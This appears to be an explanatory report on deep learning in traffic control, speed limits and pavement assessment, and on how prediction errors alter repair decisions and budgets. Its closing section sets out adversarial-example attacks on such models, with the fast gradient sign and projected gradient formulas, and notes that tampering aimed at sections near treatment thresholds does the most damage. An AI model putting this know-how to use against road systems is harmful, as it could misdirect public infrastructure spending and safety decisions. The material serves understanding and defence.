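# Adversarial and reliability risks of deep learning in traffic and road management

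## Where deep learning is used in traffic and road management

Road agencies and traffic operators use or are testing deep learning to forecast traffic, time signals, analyze camera images, find cracks and plan repairs. Much of this happens inside an intelligent transportation system (ITS), the sensors, communications and software that monitor and control traffic. A model in such a system can go wrong because somebody tampers with its inputs, or because of ordinary conditions such as rain on a lens or a road surface unlike any in its training images. The harm depends largely on who acts on the output and how soon.

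A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple cut-off, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into g(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and g is the cut-off. A deep network has many layers, each of which does this to the result of the previous one. The last layer gives the output, such as a forecast speed or a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a crack.

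In supervised training, a program sets the network's weights automatically. People collect examples with known answers, the program runs the network on them, and a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the answers. The program uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process, often millions of times. Developers hold back some examples, called the validation set, to check that the network also works on examples it wasn't trained on. But validation images usually come from the same cameras and roads as the training images, so a good validation score is weak evidence that the network will work in a different county.

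In control problems, the correct action is rarely known in advance, so developers mostly use reinforcement learning. The network outputs an action in a simulator, which returns a numerical reward, for example for reducing waiting time. Training makes actions with high rewards more likely. The method is called deep reinforcement learning when the network is deep.

### From sensor to action

A network's output has an effect only when another part of the system acts on it. Normally, the network turns sensor data into a score or forecast, and a rule or optimizer uses that to choose an action.

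Gantries over Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, show variable speed limits to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The system is unusually well documented, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it from end to end in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*. Roadside radar measures traffic, and software averages the readings over 90 seconds. For each gantry, a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning takes the speed and occupancy (the share of time vehicles cover the detector) at two nearby sensors, plus the limit intended for the next gantry downstream. It outputs one of five limits, from 30 to 70 mph.

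Fixed rules constrain that output. One removes any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream. Others move extreme limits closer to the actual traffic speed, apply the legal maximum for the section, and smooth out a lone high limit between two lower ones. The traffic centre's software makes a final check and posts the result. This process runs every 30 seconds for all 67 gantries, too fast for anyone to approve each posting.

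The system went live on 8 March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues analysed about 34 million decisions from its first six months. They report that the safety rules left up to 98% of decisions unchanged. That figure excludes gantries with lower legal maximums, where a rule must change the decision whenever traffic is light. Including those gantries lowers the share to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Even without them, the rules changed more than one in eight decisions in the eastbound peak hour. The rules therefore determine a fair share of the limits, and a false reading would have to get past them too, although the rule that matches limits to traffic speed uses speeds from the same radar.

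Road maintenance moves from data to action much more slowly. Agencies use a pavement management system (PMS), a set of data, forecasts and rules, to decide which road sections to repair, when and how. Survey vehicles photograph the surface, people or software identify the defects, and a formula turns these into a score. One common score, the pavement condition index (PCI), runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and combines cracking, roughness and other defects using a formula that differs between agencies. Engineers choose treatments from the scores, and months can pass before a crew arrives.

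### Traffic forecasts

A forecasting model uses recent speeds and counts from road detectors or phones to predict the speed or flow on each road over roughly the next few minutes to an hour. Operators use the forecast to choose diversion messages or a signal plan, so they have only minutes to spot a bad forecast.

Traffic forecasting is routine. Deep networks are common in forecasting research, but named agencies that use them to manage traffic are hard to find, and the forecasts used in live decisions may come from simpler models. For example, the Chinese signal project described below forecasts the next day's traffic with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network.

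NOCoE's *AI and TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2025), from a US centre for traffic operations staff, says that state transportation departments are evaluating AI and starting to deploy it more widely. Early results from a 50-state survey showed that they were most interested in using it for traffic management and data analysis. US DOT (2025) lists working machine-learning applications in Nebraska, Missouri and Delaware, though machine learning is a much broader category than deep networks.

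### Traffic signals

Most traffic signals today follow either a fixed timetable or actuated control, in which detectors lengthen or shorten a green within limits set by an engineer. A learned controller replaces that logic with a neural network. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller whose input is the current phase (the set of movements that have a green), the time it has run, and the number of vehicles in each approach lane, at the junction and its immediate neighbours. The controller then changes the next green by a few seconds, and repeats this every phase without human involvement.

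The reported gains in traffic signal control are large, but they come from simulations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than fixed timing and 34.4% less than actuated control at a single simulated junction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports smaller gains of 11 to 32% over a well-tuned actuated controller and warns that several problems remain before field use. Huang and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated corridor of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Their full method beat the older controllers, but versions trained on peak-hour traffic with fixed turning proportions did slightly worse than a plain timetable in off-peak traffic. A 2026 research summary, AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks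 recover faster from disruption*, says another such controller would still need calibration with local data, compliance with signal-safety rules, and real-world validation with people overseeing it.

Much of the literature on attacking signals assumes that a controller of this type already runs the junction. The best evidence that one has ever done so comes from Greater Manchester, where the British sensor company VivaCity has trialled a system that it describes as reinforcement learning. Traffic Technology Today reports that the system was first used live there in early 2020 and was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford simultaneously by that September. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the developers report that it was running one Manchester junction, Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, from 7am to 7pm without monitoring, as part of A/B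 tests. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital programme, lists trials at 15 Greater Manchester junctions over four years and further trials in Cambridge and Peterborough. VivaCity's chief executive said that journey times for motor traffic in the Cambridge pilot were similar to those under a recalibrated conventional controller.

Reinforcement learning, presumably with a deep network, has controlled real traffic signals on a public road without anyone monitoring them for at least part of the day. These accounts come largely from the developer and its partners. They are evidence of trials, but do not establish whether a learned controller still runs any of those junctions.

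*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that has less control over traffic signals than the paper's abstract suggests. The model has 3 billion parameters and was further trained by reinforcement learning. It takes a text description of the queues and writes out a choice of phase. It is deployed at ten junctions in a large Chinese city that the paper does not name. The abstract states that the model "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily", but according to the appendix, regulation and safety requirements rule out direct, fully online control. For routine traffic, the model drafts a timing plan from the next day's forecast, and experts at the traffic authority review and approve it before it takes effect. Live changes are made only for incidents, under expert supervision.

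Zou and colleagues compared this arrangement with manual control in alternate weeks over six weeks. The average queue in the evening peak fell from 34.5 to 31.3, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour. The people who would catch a bad plan therefore spend about a quarter as long on the job.

Learned traffic signal control is still in pilot use. The strongest example of deep reinforcement learning continuously controlling a public road is still Interstate 24, where it sets speed limits but does not control traffic lights.

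### Cameras

A detection network takes a video frame and outputs boxes, each with a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian) and a score, many times a second. Tracking software joins the boxes into counts and paths. This technology is routine, and the projects above use it. The Chinese junctions combine a detection network with radar to measure queues. On Interstate 24, Tennessee has 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road to reconstruct the paths of individual vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues used those paths to evaluate the speed-limit warnings. Where a camera feeds a signal controller directly, nobody checks the images first, and a failure to detect a cyclist can, within seconds, mean that the cyclist gets no green light.

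Enforcement cameras use similar networks to help decide whether to issue a fine. Plate-reading software, which is routine in many countries, takes a still image and outputs a string of characters with a score. Other networks detect a phone in a driver's hand. An authority issues the fine days or weeks later, often after a person has checked the image.

### Pavements and bridges

Crack and pothole detectors take an image of the road surface, from a survey vehicle or an ordinary dashcam, and output boxes or outlines labelled with a defect type. In the survey for the National Academies' *AI Applications for Automatic Pavement Condition Evaluation* (2024), 8 of 43 state transportation departments used AI to analyse their automated pavement surveys, 18 did not, and 12 were unsure whether they did. Only one department named neural networks as its method. Of the 24 departments that answered a question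 about difficulties, six reported trouble with accuracy, precision and repeatability.

Dashcam services are spreading alongside the specialised surveys. Alabama has started to use Blyncsy, which applies AI to images from vehicles already on the road, and Ohio is testing a set of tools in cars that Honda supplied, according to ENR's *Cameras, AI and Sensors Bring New Tools for Road Inspection*. The vendor's figure that more than 80% of state departments "have deployed or are considering" Blyncsy combines departments that use it with those that are only considering it. Crack detection is thus in routine use at a few agencies and in pilots at others. Hu, Rayhana and colleagues (2026), in *Computational intelligence for road pavement condition assessment*, review the research and find a persistent gap between how algorithms score and what engineers need.

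Deterioration forecasting predicts a road's condition in future years from its survey scores, age, traffic and climate. Departments use these predictions to choose the type and timing of treatments and to set future budgets, as the National Academies describe. Asset managers typically make such decisions once a year. The forecasts are routine, but most use simpler statistical curves, and deep networks remain largely a research topic here.

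The use of deep learning in bridge monitoring is also mostly at the research stage, with some trials. Models take vibration and strain readings, or drone photographs, and flag possible damage. An engineer then decides whether to inspect more closely, restrict heavy vehicles or close the bridge, within hours for an alarm or over months for slow change.

### The Texas pavement-image project

Since 2017, vehicles with laser cameras have scanned about 100,000 lane miles a year for the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT). The contractors who collect the images use different systems and file formats. TxDOT wanted to depend less on these contractors and to assess its roads faster and more accurately than the existing image-processing software allowed. A team at Texas State University worked on this from September 2022 to March 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence for Pavement Condition Assessment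 from 2D/3D Surface Images* (Gong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The team built a library of 19,418 images in a national standard format, pairing ordinary brightness images with depth maps. People marked some 41,600 defects by hand, across asphalt, jointed concrete and continuously reinforced concrete. The team then trained networks from the YOLO family, which find and classify objects in a single pass. Written rules convert the networks' bounding boxes into the categories of the state's rating manual, and a formula turns those into a distress score, Texas's counterpart to the PCI. A score of 100 is best, and anything below 80 indicates problems. TxDOT received the whole system as a software application.

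Gong and colleagues measure accuracy by mAP50, on which a perfect model scores 1. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of real defects the model finds, over all confidence thresholds, and mAP50 is the mean of average precision over defect types. On validation images, the models scored above 0.80 for asphalt, above 0.70 for jointed concrete and above 0.75 for continuously reinforced concrete.

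The harder test used images from 2024 in Brazoria County, which had contributed nothing to the library. Some defect types held up there and others collapsed:

| Defect and pavement | Training | Validation | Brazoria County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal crack, asphalt | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Alligator cracking, asphalt | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Longitudinal crack, jointed concrete | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
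| Asphalt patch, jointed concrete | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Transverse crack, continuously reinforced concrete | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Longitudinal crack, continuously reinforced concrete | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The team judged eight defect classes ready for use and said 18 needed more testing or improvement. The ready classes are mostly common cracks with many training examples. On jointed concrete, only joints and slab edges passed, and these look more like normal parts of the road than damage. The 18 include alligator cracking, a network of connected cracks that often indicates structural failure. The distress score multiplies values for all the defect types, so if the model misses one type, the score will be too high even if it detects the others well.

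The team also had difficulty making the system independent of contractors. When they adapted a trained model to images from a second vendor, labelled with the same defect definitions, its scores on the original images fell to nearly zero. Training one model on both sets together avoided this, which suggests that TxDOT would need labelled images from each new vendor before switching. Later versions of the network raised validation scores on all three pavement types, but the software TxDOT received uses the earlier version.

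People still have to label new images, and Gong and colleagues recommend a larger and more varied pilot. *TXST team develops more accurate way to evaluate road conditions*, a 2026 Texas State University statement on the project's second phase, describes data analysis as still reliant on manual review and lists automatic scoring of damage severity among the next steps. Texas therefore has working software and a completed pilot but does not use the software routinely statewide. In the 2024 survey, the National Academies list Texas among the states unsure whether AI analysed their pavement surveys. The state was paying for this project at the time, and the most likely explanation for its uncertainty is that it could not inspect its contractor's software.

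### How long an error can go unnoticed

The times below are rough, and follow from how often each decision recurs and whether a person sees it first.

| Use | Decision, and who makes it | Status of deep learning | Time to notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecasting | Diversions and signal plans; operators or software | Mostly research, some pilots | Minutes |
| Signal control | Next phase or green time; software, or experts who approve a plan | Pilot | Seconds if live; hours with prior approval |
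| Variable speed limits | Posted limit; software within fixed rules | In operation on Interstate 24 | 30 seconds |
| Camera detection | Counts, alerts and inputs to signals; software | Routine | Seconds if it feeds a signal |
| Camera enforcement | Fine; authority, often after human review | Routine for number plates | Days to weeks |
| Crack and pothole detection | Condition score, then repair; engineers | Routine at a few agencies, pilot at others | Weeks to months |
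| Deterioration forecasting | Treatment, year and budget; asset managers | Mostly research | A year or more |
| Bridge monitoring | Inspection, weight limit or closure; engineers | Mostly research, some trials | Hours to months |

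## How prediction errors change road maintenance decisions

Road agencies plan most repairs by comparing a section's condition score with fixed thresholds. Even a large prediction error doesn't affect the plan if the true and predicted scores fall on the same side of every threshold. But when the true score is close to a threshold, an error of one or two points can change the treatment. A model's accuracy and the effect of its errors on repair decisions therefore need separate measures.

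### Prediction error and decision error

Let s be the true condition of a road section and ŝ the condition that a model predicts. The prediction error is ŝ − s. Now let a(s) be the cheapest suitable action for a road in condition s, and let C(a, s) be the full cost of taking action a when the true condition is s, including later repairs and the cost to drivers of a bad surface. The decision error is then

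D = C(a(ŝ), s) − C(a(s), s)

The first term is the cost of acting on the prediction, and the second is the cost of acting on the truth. If the prediction and the truth lead to the same action, D is zero, however large the prediction error. D cannot be negative because a(s) is defined as the cheapest choice.

Operations researchers use the same quantity to train models. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) reviews that work and gives a small example of why it is needed. A driver chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on x, a number describing conditions such as the weather. The better choice switches at about x = 1. A standard least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the switch at about x = 4, so it picks the wrong route for values in between. A second line fits the data much worse but puts the switch in nearly the right place, so choosing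 between the two models by accuracy would lead to worse decisions.

The mAP50 scores of the Texas crack detectors measure prediction error, so a missed crack lowers the score by the same amount whether the road is nearly new or one point from a treatment threshold.

The formula is harder to apply to a real agency because agencies usually choose treatments from a table or decision tree, which may not give the cheapest action. A wrong score can then lead to a better treatment by luck. Most studies of pavement data avoid this problem by measuring how many treatments change or how much the planned budget changes. Both measures are easier to calculate than D, but neither is quite equivalent to it.

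### How one missed defect changes a treatment

Iowa's formulas for asphalt roads are simple enough to follow by hand. Hosseini and Smadi (2021), in *How Prediction Accuracy Can Affect the Decision-Making Process in Pavement Management System*, set them out. Every index uses the same 0 to 100 scale as the PCI:

Cracking index = 0.2 × transverse + 0.1 × longitudinal + 0.3 × wheel-path + 0.4 × alligator

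PCI = 0.4 × cracking index + 0.4 × riding index + 0.2 × rutting index

Each of the four terms in the first formula is a sub-index for one type of crack. The riding index measures roughness, and the rutting index measures the depth of the grooves that tyres press into the surface. For interstate highways, Iowa rates a PCI of 76 or more as good, 51 to 75 as fair, and 50 or less as poor.

Take a section with crack sub-indices of 70, 80, 60 and 40, in the order of the formula, a riding index of 45 and a rutting index of 40:

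Cracking index = 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 56

PCI = 0.4 × 56 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 = 48.4

Suppose that a detection model misses all the alligator cracking on this road, which is rated poor. The alligator cracking sub-index becomes 100, the cracking index rises to 80, and the pavement condition index (PCI) becomes 58.0, which is rated fair. Under the decision table that Hosseini and Smadi adapted from the state's, the treatment appears to change from functional rehabilitation, at $220,000 per lane-mile, to a thin surface treatment, at $25,000. The agency would spend $195,000 less per lane-mile and lay a thin surface over what may be a structural failure.

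A much smaller miss would also take the road across the threshold. Alligator cracking has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the PCI, so the score reaches 50 once the alligator sub-index is 10 points too high. Iowa sets that sub-index to zero when cracking reaches 360 square metres per kilometre, with severe cracks counted more heavily. If the deduction is proportional to the area, this road has 216 square metres of cracking per kilometre, and it crosses the threshold if a model misses a little more than 36 of them, or about one sixth.

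The same failure on a better road doesn't change the treatment decision. Suppose the alligator sub-index is again 40, but the other crack sub-indices are 100, the riding index is 95 and the rutting index is 90. The true PCI is 86.4, and missing all the alligator cracking raises the predicted PCI to 96.0. The prediction error is 9.6 points on both roads, but on the better road the true and predicted PCI are both above 80, where Iowa's table prescribes no treatment for asphalt.

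The effect of a missed defect also depends on the scoring formula. In Iowa's weighted sum, alligator cracking can take at most 16 points off the PCI. The Texas distress score has no such cap because it multiplies the values for each type of defect. *GIS-Based Probabilistic Approach for Assessing and Enhancing Infrastructure Data Quality* (Saliminejad, 2012) explains that each value is between 0 and 1, where 1 means the defect is absent, and that the score is 100 times their product. If alligator cracking has a value of 0.6 and the other defects multiply to 0.9, the score is 54. If a model misses the cracking, the score is 90. A detector that misses alligator cracking can therefore distort the Texas score more than Iowa's.

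### Over-rating and under-rating

If a model under-rates a road, predicting a worse condition than the true one, the agency may pay for a treatment the road doesn't need. If the model over-rates the road, predicting a better condition than the true one, the road may go untreated until it needs a more expensive treatment.

Iowa's prices give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a thin surface treatment costs $25,000 per lane-mile, and a road that needs one and doesn't get it will later need functional rehabilitation at $220,000 per lane-mile. Let p be the probability that the road needs treatment now. Treating it costs $25,000 whether or not it needs treatment, and waiting costs $220,000 × p on average, so treatment is cheaper when p is above 25,000 / 220,000, or about 11%. This ignores the benefit of delaying the spending and assumes that the thin treatment always works, so the true threshold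 would be somewhat higher, though probably still well below one half.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, analyse this kind of rule in general, mostly with medical examples. They measure a rule by its regret, which is the probability that it picks the worse option multiplied by the loss when it does. If the model has the right form and enough data, the threshold calculated from the costs is the best one. If the model cannot represent the true pattern, that threshold may be wrong, and a conventional cut-off such as one half can also do badly. In some cases, a small, noisy sample gave lower worst-case regret than unlimited data, because the noise moved some predictions back to the correct side of the threshold. This gives a road agency a reason to choose a crack detector's confidence cut-off and the treatment threshold together,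 rather than leave the cut-off to a vendor who tunes it for the best detection score without information about repair prices.

Errors also differ in how they spread across a road network. Random error scatters scores around their true values, so some roads score too high and others too low. Systematic error, which a badly calibrated camera might cause, shifts all the scores in the same direction. Over thousands of sections, random errors cancel out in the average score, but the budget doesn't depend on that average.

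### Errors across a Texas district

Saliminejad tested both kinds of error on the state highway network in the Bryan district of Texas, which had 7,299 half-mile sections (about 3,650 miles) in 2011. The dissertation removes obvious outliers from that year's distress scores, treats the remaining scores as the truth, and adds errors to them. It then simulates ten years of the state's planning process. Each year, the process assigns each section either no work or one of four treatments, from preventive maintenance to heavy rehabilitation, with the goal of keeping 90% of sections at a distress score of 80 or more. The simulation uses conventional curves to model deterioration, but the results apply equally to neural network errors of the same size and pattern, because the source of an error doesn't affect the calculation.

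Lowering every score by only 2 points distorted the estimated annual budget by as much as 50%. Raising scores had a weaker effect because most sections in the district already score well above the value that triggers a repair, so only the minority below it can drop out of the programme. Lowering scores can push many sound sections below the trigger.

Saliminejad drew random errors from a normal distribution with an average of zero, so increases and decreases were equally likely. The errors still raised the budget because the decreases created more repairs than the increases removed. At the 95% confidence level, the budget could be up to 50% too high with a standard deviation of 4 points, and up to 85% too high with a standard deviation of 10 points.

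The treatments of individual roads changed more than the network totals suggest. When prediction errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of sections due for maintenance rose by 2.91 percentage points and the share due for rehabilitation by 1.43. But 10.92% of all sections got a different treatment. Many of these changes offset each other in the totals, so a manager who checked only the totals would miss most of them.

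Errors of this size can pass an agency's own checks. Saliminejad describes a Texas rule that accepts a county's data if more than 90% of re-surveyed sections are within 15 points of the original score. Both surveys contain error, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times that of either survey. The rule therefore permits a standard deviation of about 6.4 points in each survey, enough to make the budget up to 80% too high. Virginia required 95% of sections to be within 10 points, which permits about 3.5 points and a budget up to 50% too high. Both budget figures are upper limits from a simulation, and the rules may have changed since. Saliminejad also cites a case from practice in Virginia, where a quality-control programme for survey data changed the predicted maintenance treatments by 21%.

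The dissertation concludes that under-rating roads affects PMS outputs more than over-rating does. This is true of the planned budget, but it doesn't show that over-rating is safer, because the simulation plans all ten years from the altered scores and so leaves out the later cost of neglecting over-rated roads. Under-rating affects more roads in a network mostly in good condition, while over-rating can cost more per affected road. Which error costs more in total depends on how many roads are just above or just below a threshold.

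### Twenty years of treatment costs in Iowa

Hosseini and Smadi used Iowa's pavement records from 1998 to 2018 to forecast the condition of sample road sections over 20 years. Their model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a road's yearly condition data in order and carries information forward from each year to the next. They generated random errors with an average of zero, based on the spread of the differences between forecast and actual values, and added them to the individual condition indices at five levels, from 10% to 90%. They then recalculated the pavement condition index (PCI) and used the state's decision trees and unit prices to find the cost of treatment. The errors changed the PCI of asphalt sections by up to 3 points at the lowest level and up to 25 at the highest.

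| Added error | Asphalt ($ million) | Composite ($ million) | Concrete ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 53.89 | 74.41 |
| 10% | 62.92 | 90.71 | 74.94 |
| 30% | 75.21 | 76.04 | 78.61 |
| 50% | 91.73 | 114.12 | 90.13 |
| 70% | 101.87 | 103.08 | 88.53 |
| 90% | 92.95 | 155.48 | 107.77 |

The cost rose by 72% for asphalt, 189% for composite pavement (usually asphalt over concrete) and 45% for concrete as the added error went from zero to the highest level. Hosseini and Smadi explain that some sections got work they didn't need, while others had urgent work delayed and then needed more expensive treatment. They also tested a budget 15% below the total cost. The programme's benefit, measured by how much the treatments raised the condition curve over time, fell by 2% to 8% for asphalt, 4% to 22% for composite and 6% to 20% for concrete.

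All 15 scenarios with added error cost more than the forecast without it, so the general direction is believable, but the individual amounts are much less reliable. Costs don't rise steadily with the error level. Asphalt is most expensive at the 70% level, and composite pavement costs more with 10% error than with 30%. The samples were small, with 50 asphalt, 80 composite and 80 concrete sections of different lengths. Reconstruction costs $600,000 to $750,000 per lane-mile, so a few sections that cross into that category can change the total noticeably. Hosseini and Smadi give one figure for each level and no range, so readers can't separate the effect of the error level from chance.

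The first row comes from the LSTM's own forecast, which already contains errors, so it isn't the true cost either. The experiment shows how sensitive the plan is to extra noise, but provides little evidence of how much money a more accurate model would save.

Random noise is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Random errors partly cancel inside the PCI. If the cracking, riding and rutting indices of an asphalt road have independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the PCI error is

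√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) × σ = 0.6σ

If somebody raises all three indices by σ, the PCI rises by the full σ. A person who deliberately alters inspection data can also choose the direction of the change and concentrate on sections near a threshold. Hosseini and Smadi's experiment averages over accidental errors, most of which do little harm. An attacker looks for the largest decision error that a given amount of tampering can cause, and the network-wide average gives almost no information about the size of that error.

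### Which measurements matter most

A study for Tennessee's transportation department found that the effect of an error depends on which measurement is wrong. In *Quality Improvement and Application of TDOT Pavement Management Systems (PMS) Data*, Huang and Jia (2015) altered one measurement at a time in the 2013 condition data for about 8,094 miles of highway, then reran the state's decision tree.

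Changing rut depths by 20% up or down altered the share of sections in any treatment category by less than 2 percentage points. Ruts in Tennessee are generally shallow, so even a 20% increase leaves most of them well below the depth that triggers work. Treatment choices were more sensitive to errors in roughness. A 5% error changed the share of sections assigned one common treatment, milling off the top layer and laying a thick overlay, by about 3 points, and a 10% error changed it by up to 6.3 points. Requiring the same percentage accuracy for both measurements would put effort into measuring rut depths that the decision tree hardly uses.

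Leaving out 15% of the total extent of the damage changed the maintenance plan only slightly, but putting cracks in the wrong severity class had a large effect, even when the survey found every crack and measured its full extent. Tennessee sets severity by crack width, so a crack close to the boundary between two classes can easily be misclassified. In the simulations, these errors distorted the state's distress index most between about 2.5 and 4 on its five-point scale, a range that includes the treatment threshold of 3. Huang and Jia assumed the misclassification rates from experience, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still matters to buyers of crack-detection software, because a detector can have an excellent detection rate and grade severity badly.

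Louisiana has evidence from a working survey system. Wu and Emtiaz (2022), in *Quality Management of Cracking Distress Survey in Flexible Pavements*, compared a vendor's automated crack measurements from 2017 with a careful manual survey of the same images, covering 23 road sections with a total length of 28.6 miles and nine shorter calibration sites. Over 50-foot lengths, the results were:

| Crack type | False positives | Missed cracks |
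|---|---|---|
| Alligator | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Longitudinal | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Transverse | 8.8% | 1.4% |

Louisiana's system produced more false positives than misses for every type of crack. It also overestimated medium-severity cracking over the tenth-of-a-mile lengths that the state uses for planning. Wu and Emtiaz conclude that this may have lowered the cracking index and changed the choice of treatment. The system therefore tended to under-rate roads, and under-rating inflates budgets in the Texas simulation. The newer Texas detectors can make the opposite error. They missed defects in Gong and colleagues' Brazoria County test, which would make roads look better than they are. If an agency replaces one system with another, its estimated repair needs could change sharply even if its roads stay the same.

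### How accurate are deep-learning forecasts?

The studies above mostly set the size of the error and then calculate its effect. A separate Texas study, *Deep Learning-Based Pavement Performance Modeling Using Multiple Distress Indicators* (Gao, Han and Chen, 2026), indicates how large forecasting errors are with deep learning. It appeared in a journal in 2023 and as a preprint only in 2026. The team trained three kinds of network on state data from more than 100,000 asphalt sections. Each network used condition and repair records from 2000 to 2017 to predict a section's condition in 2018, and the team tested it on the 20% of sections kept out of training.

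They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences from the average. A perfect forecast scores 1. Predicting the average for every section scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The best result of the three networks for each indicator was:

| Indicator | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Ride score | 0.79 |
| Average roughness | 0.76 |
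| Average rut depth | 0.52 |
| Overall condition score | 0.42 |
| Distress score | 0.30 |
| Longitudinal cracking | 0.24 |
| Alligator cracking | −0.67 |

Roughness forecasts are useful, probably because agencies measure roughness more consistently than cracks, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Forecasts of surface damage are poor. The distress score had an R² of 0.30, so its typical error was 84% as large as if the network had predicted the average for every road. For alligator cracking, predicting the average would have been more accurate than any of the networks. Some rarer defects had R² values in the negative millions, but these exaggerate how bad the forecasts were. The defects hardly vary between sections, so the R² formula divides by a number close to zero.

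The distress score also determines repairs in Saliminejad's simulation, where errors of a few points distorted the budget. Gao and colleagues didn't feed their forecasts into a maintenance plan, so the effect of their errors on maintenance decisions is unknown. They also predicted only one year ahead, while plans cover ten or twenty years, and forecasts that far ahead are likely to be worse. On this evidence, an agency could reasonably use such a model to plan for roughness across its road network, but should not use it to choose treatments for cracked roads without a fresh survey.

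Some newer planning methods include the cost of a fresh survey in the decision. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (2024) describes a simulated maintenance planner that chooses inspections as well as repairs. It can measure roughness with a precise inspection, which has a standard error of 0.08 metres per kilometre and costs $0.10 per square metre of road, or a cheaper one, which has a standard error of 0.32 and costs $0.03. It can also skip the inspection. On Iowa's scale, these errors equal about 0.9 and 3.7 PCI points respectively. At these assumed prices, the precise inspection would cost roughly $590 for a mile of standard 12-foot lane, compared with the $195,000 difference between treatments in the Iowa example. According to Liu, new data is most valuable close to the point where the decision changes. An agency with money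 for only a few precise surveys should use them on roads whose predicted scores are close to a treatment threshold.

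## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker can reach

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong output. The definition includes limits because without them anyone could make any model fail, for example by swapping a photograph of a cracked road for one of a new road. In most research, the limits keep the altered input so close to the original that the correct answer stays the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers described such inputs for spam filters in 2004. About a decade later, others found that barely visible changes to a photograph could make deep networks give wrong outputs.

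### Wrong labels and wrong numbers

A classifier outputs a label, such as "crack" or "no crack". Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f(x) the label the classifier gives. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here d measures the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the attack budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker can alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε.

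Some papers compare the new label with the classifier's original label instead of the correct one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, write the condition as f(x) ≠ f(x + r), where r is the change. Under that definition, a change that makes a detector notice a crack it had missed would count as a successful attack.

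Neither condition works for a model that predicts a number, because a traffic forecast is almost never exactly right and almost any change to the input moves it slightly. The definition needs a minimum error, t. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least t, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ t. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) measures the error from the true value, y, in a chosen direction, which for an increase gives f(x′) ≥ y + t.

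A road agency can set t using its own decision rules. The poor road in the Iowa example had a true PCI of 48.4, and its rating changes above 50, so an attack succeeds if it adds a little over 1.6 points.

These definitions assume that the attack does not change the correct output. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) concedes that this is "not absolutely true" and assumes it for simplicity. In traffic it can be plainly false. If an attacker drives 30 real cars past a detector, the true count rises too, so the detector's higher count is correct.

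### How an attacker finds the change

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained maximization:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss function, and θ stands for all the network's weights. The change δ contains one number for each input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that alter no pixel's value by more than ε.

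A quick way to get an approximate answer is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, so every input moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

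The method takes one large step and assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. In a deep network it usually doesn't, so projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

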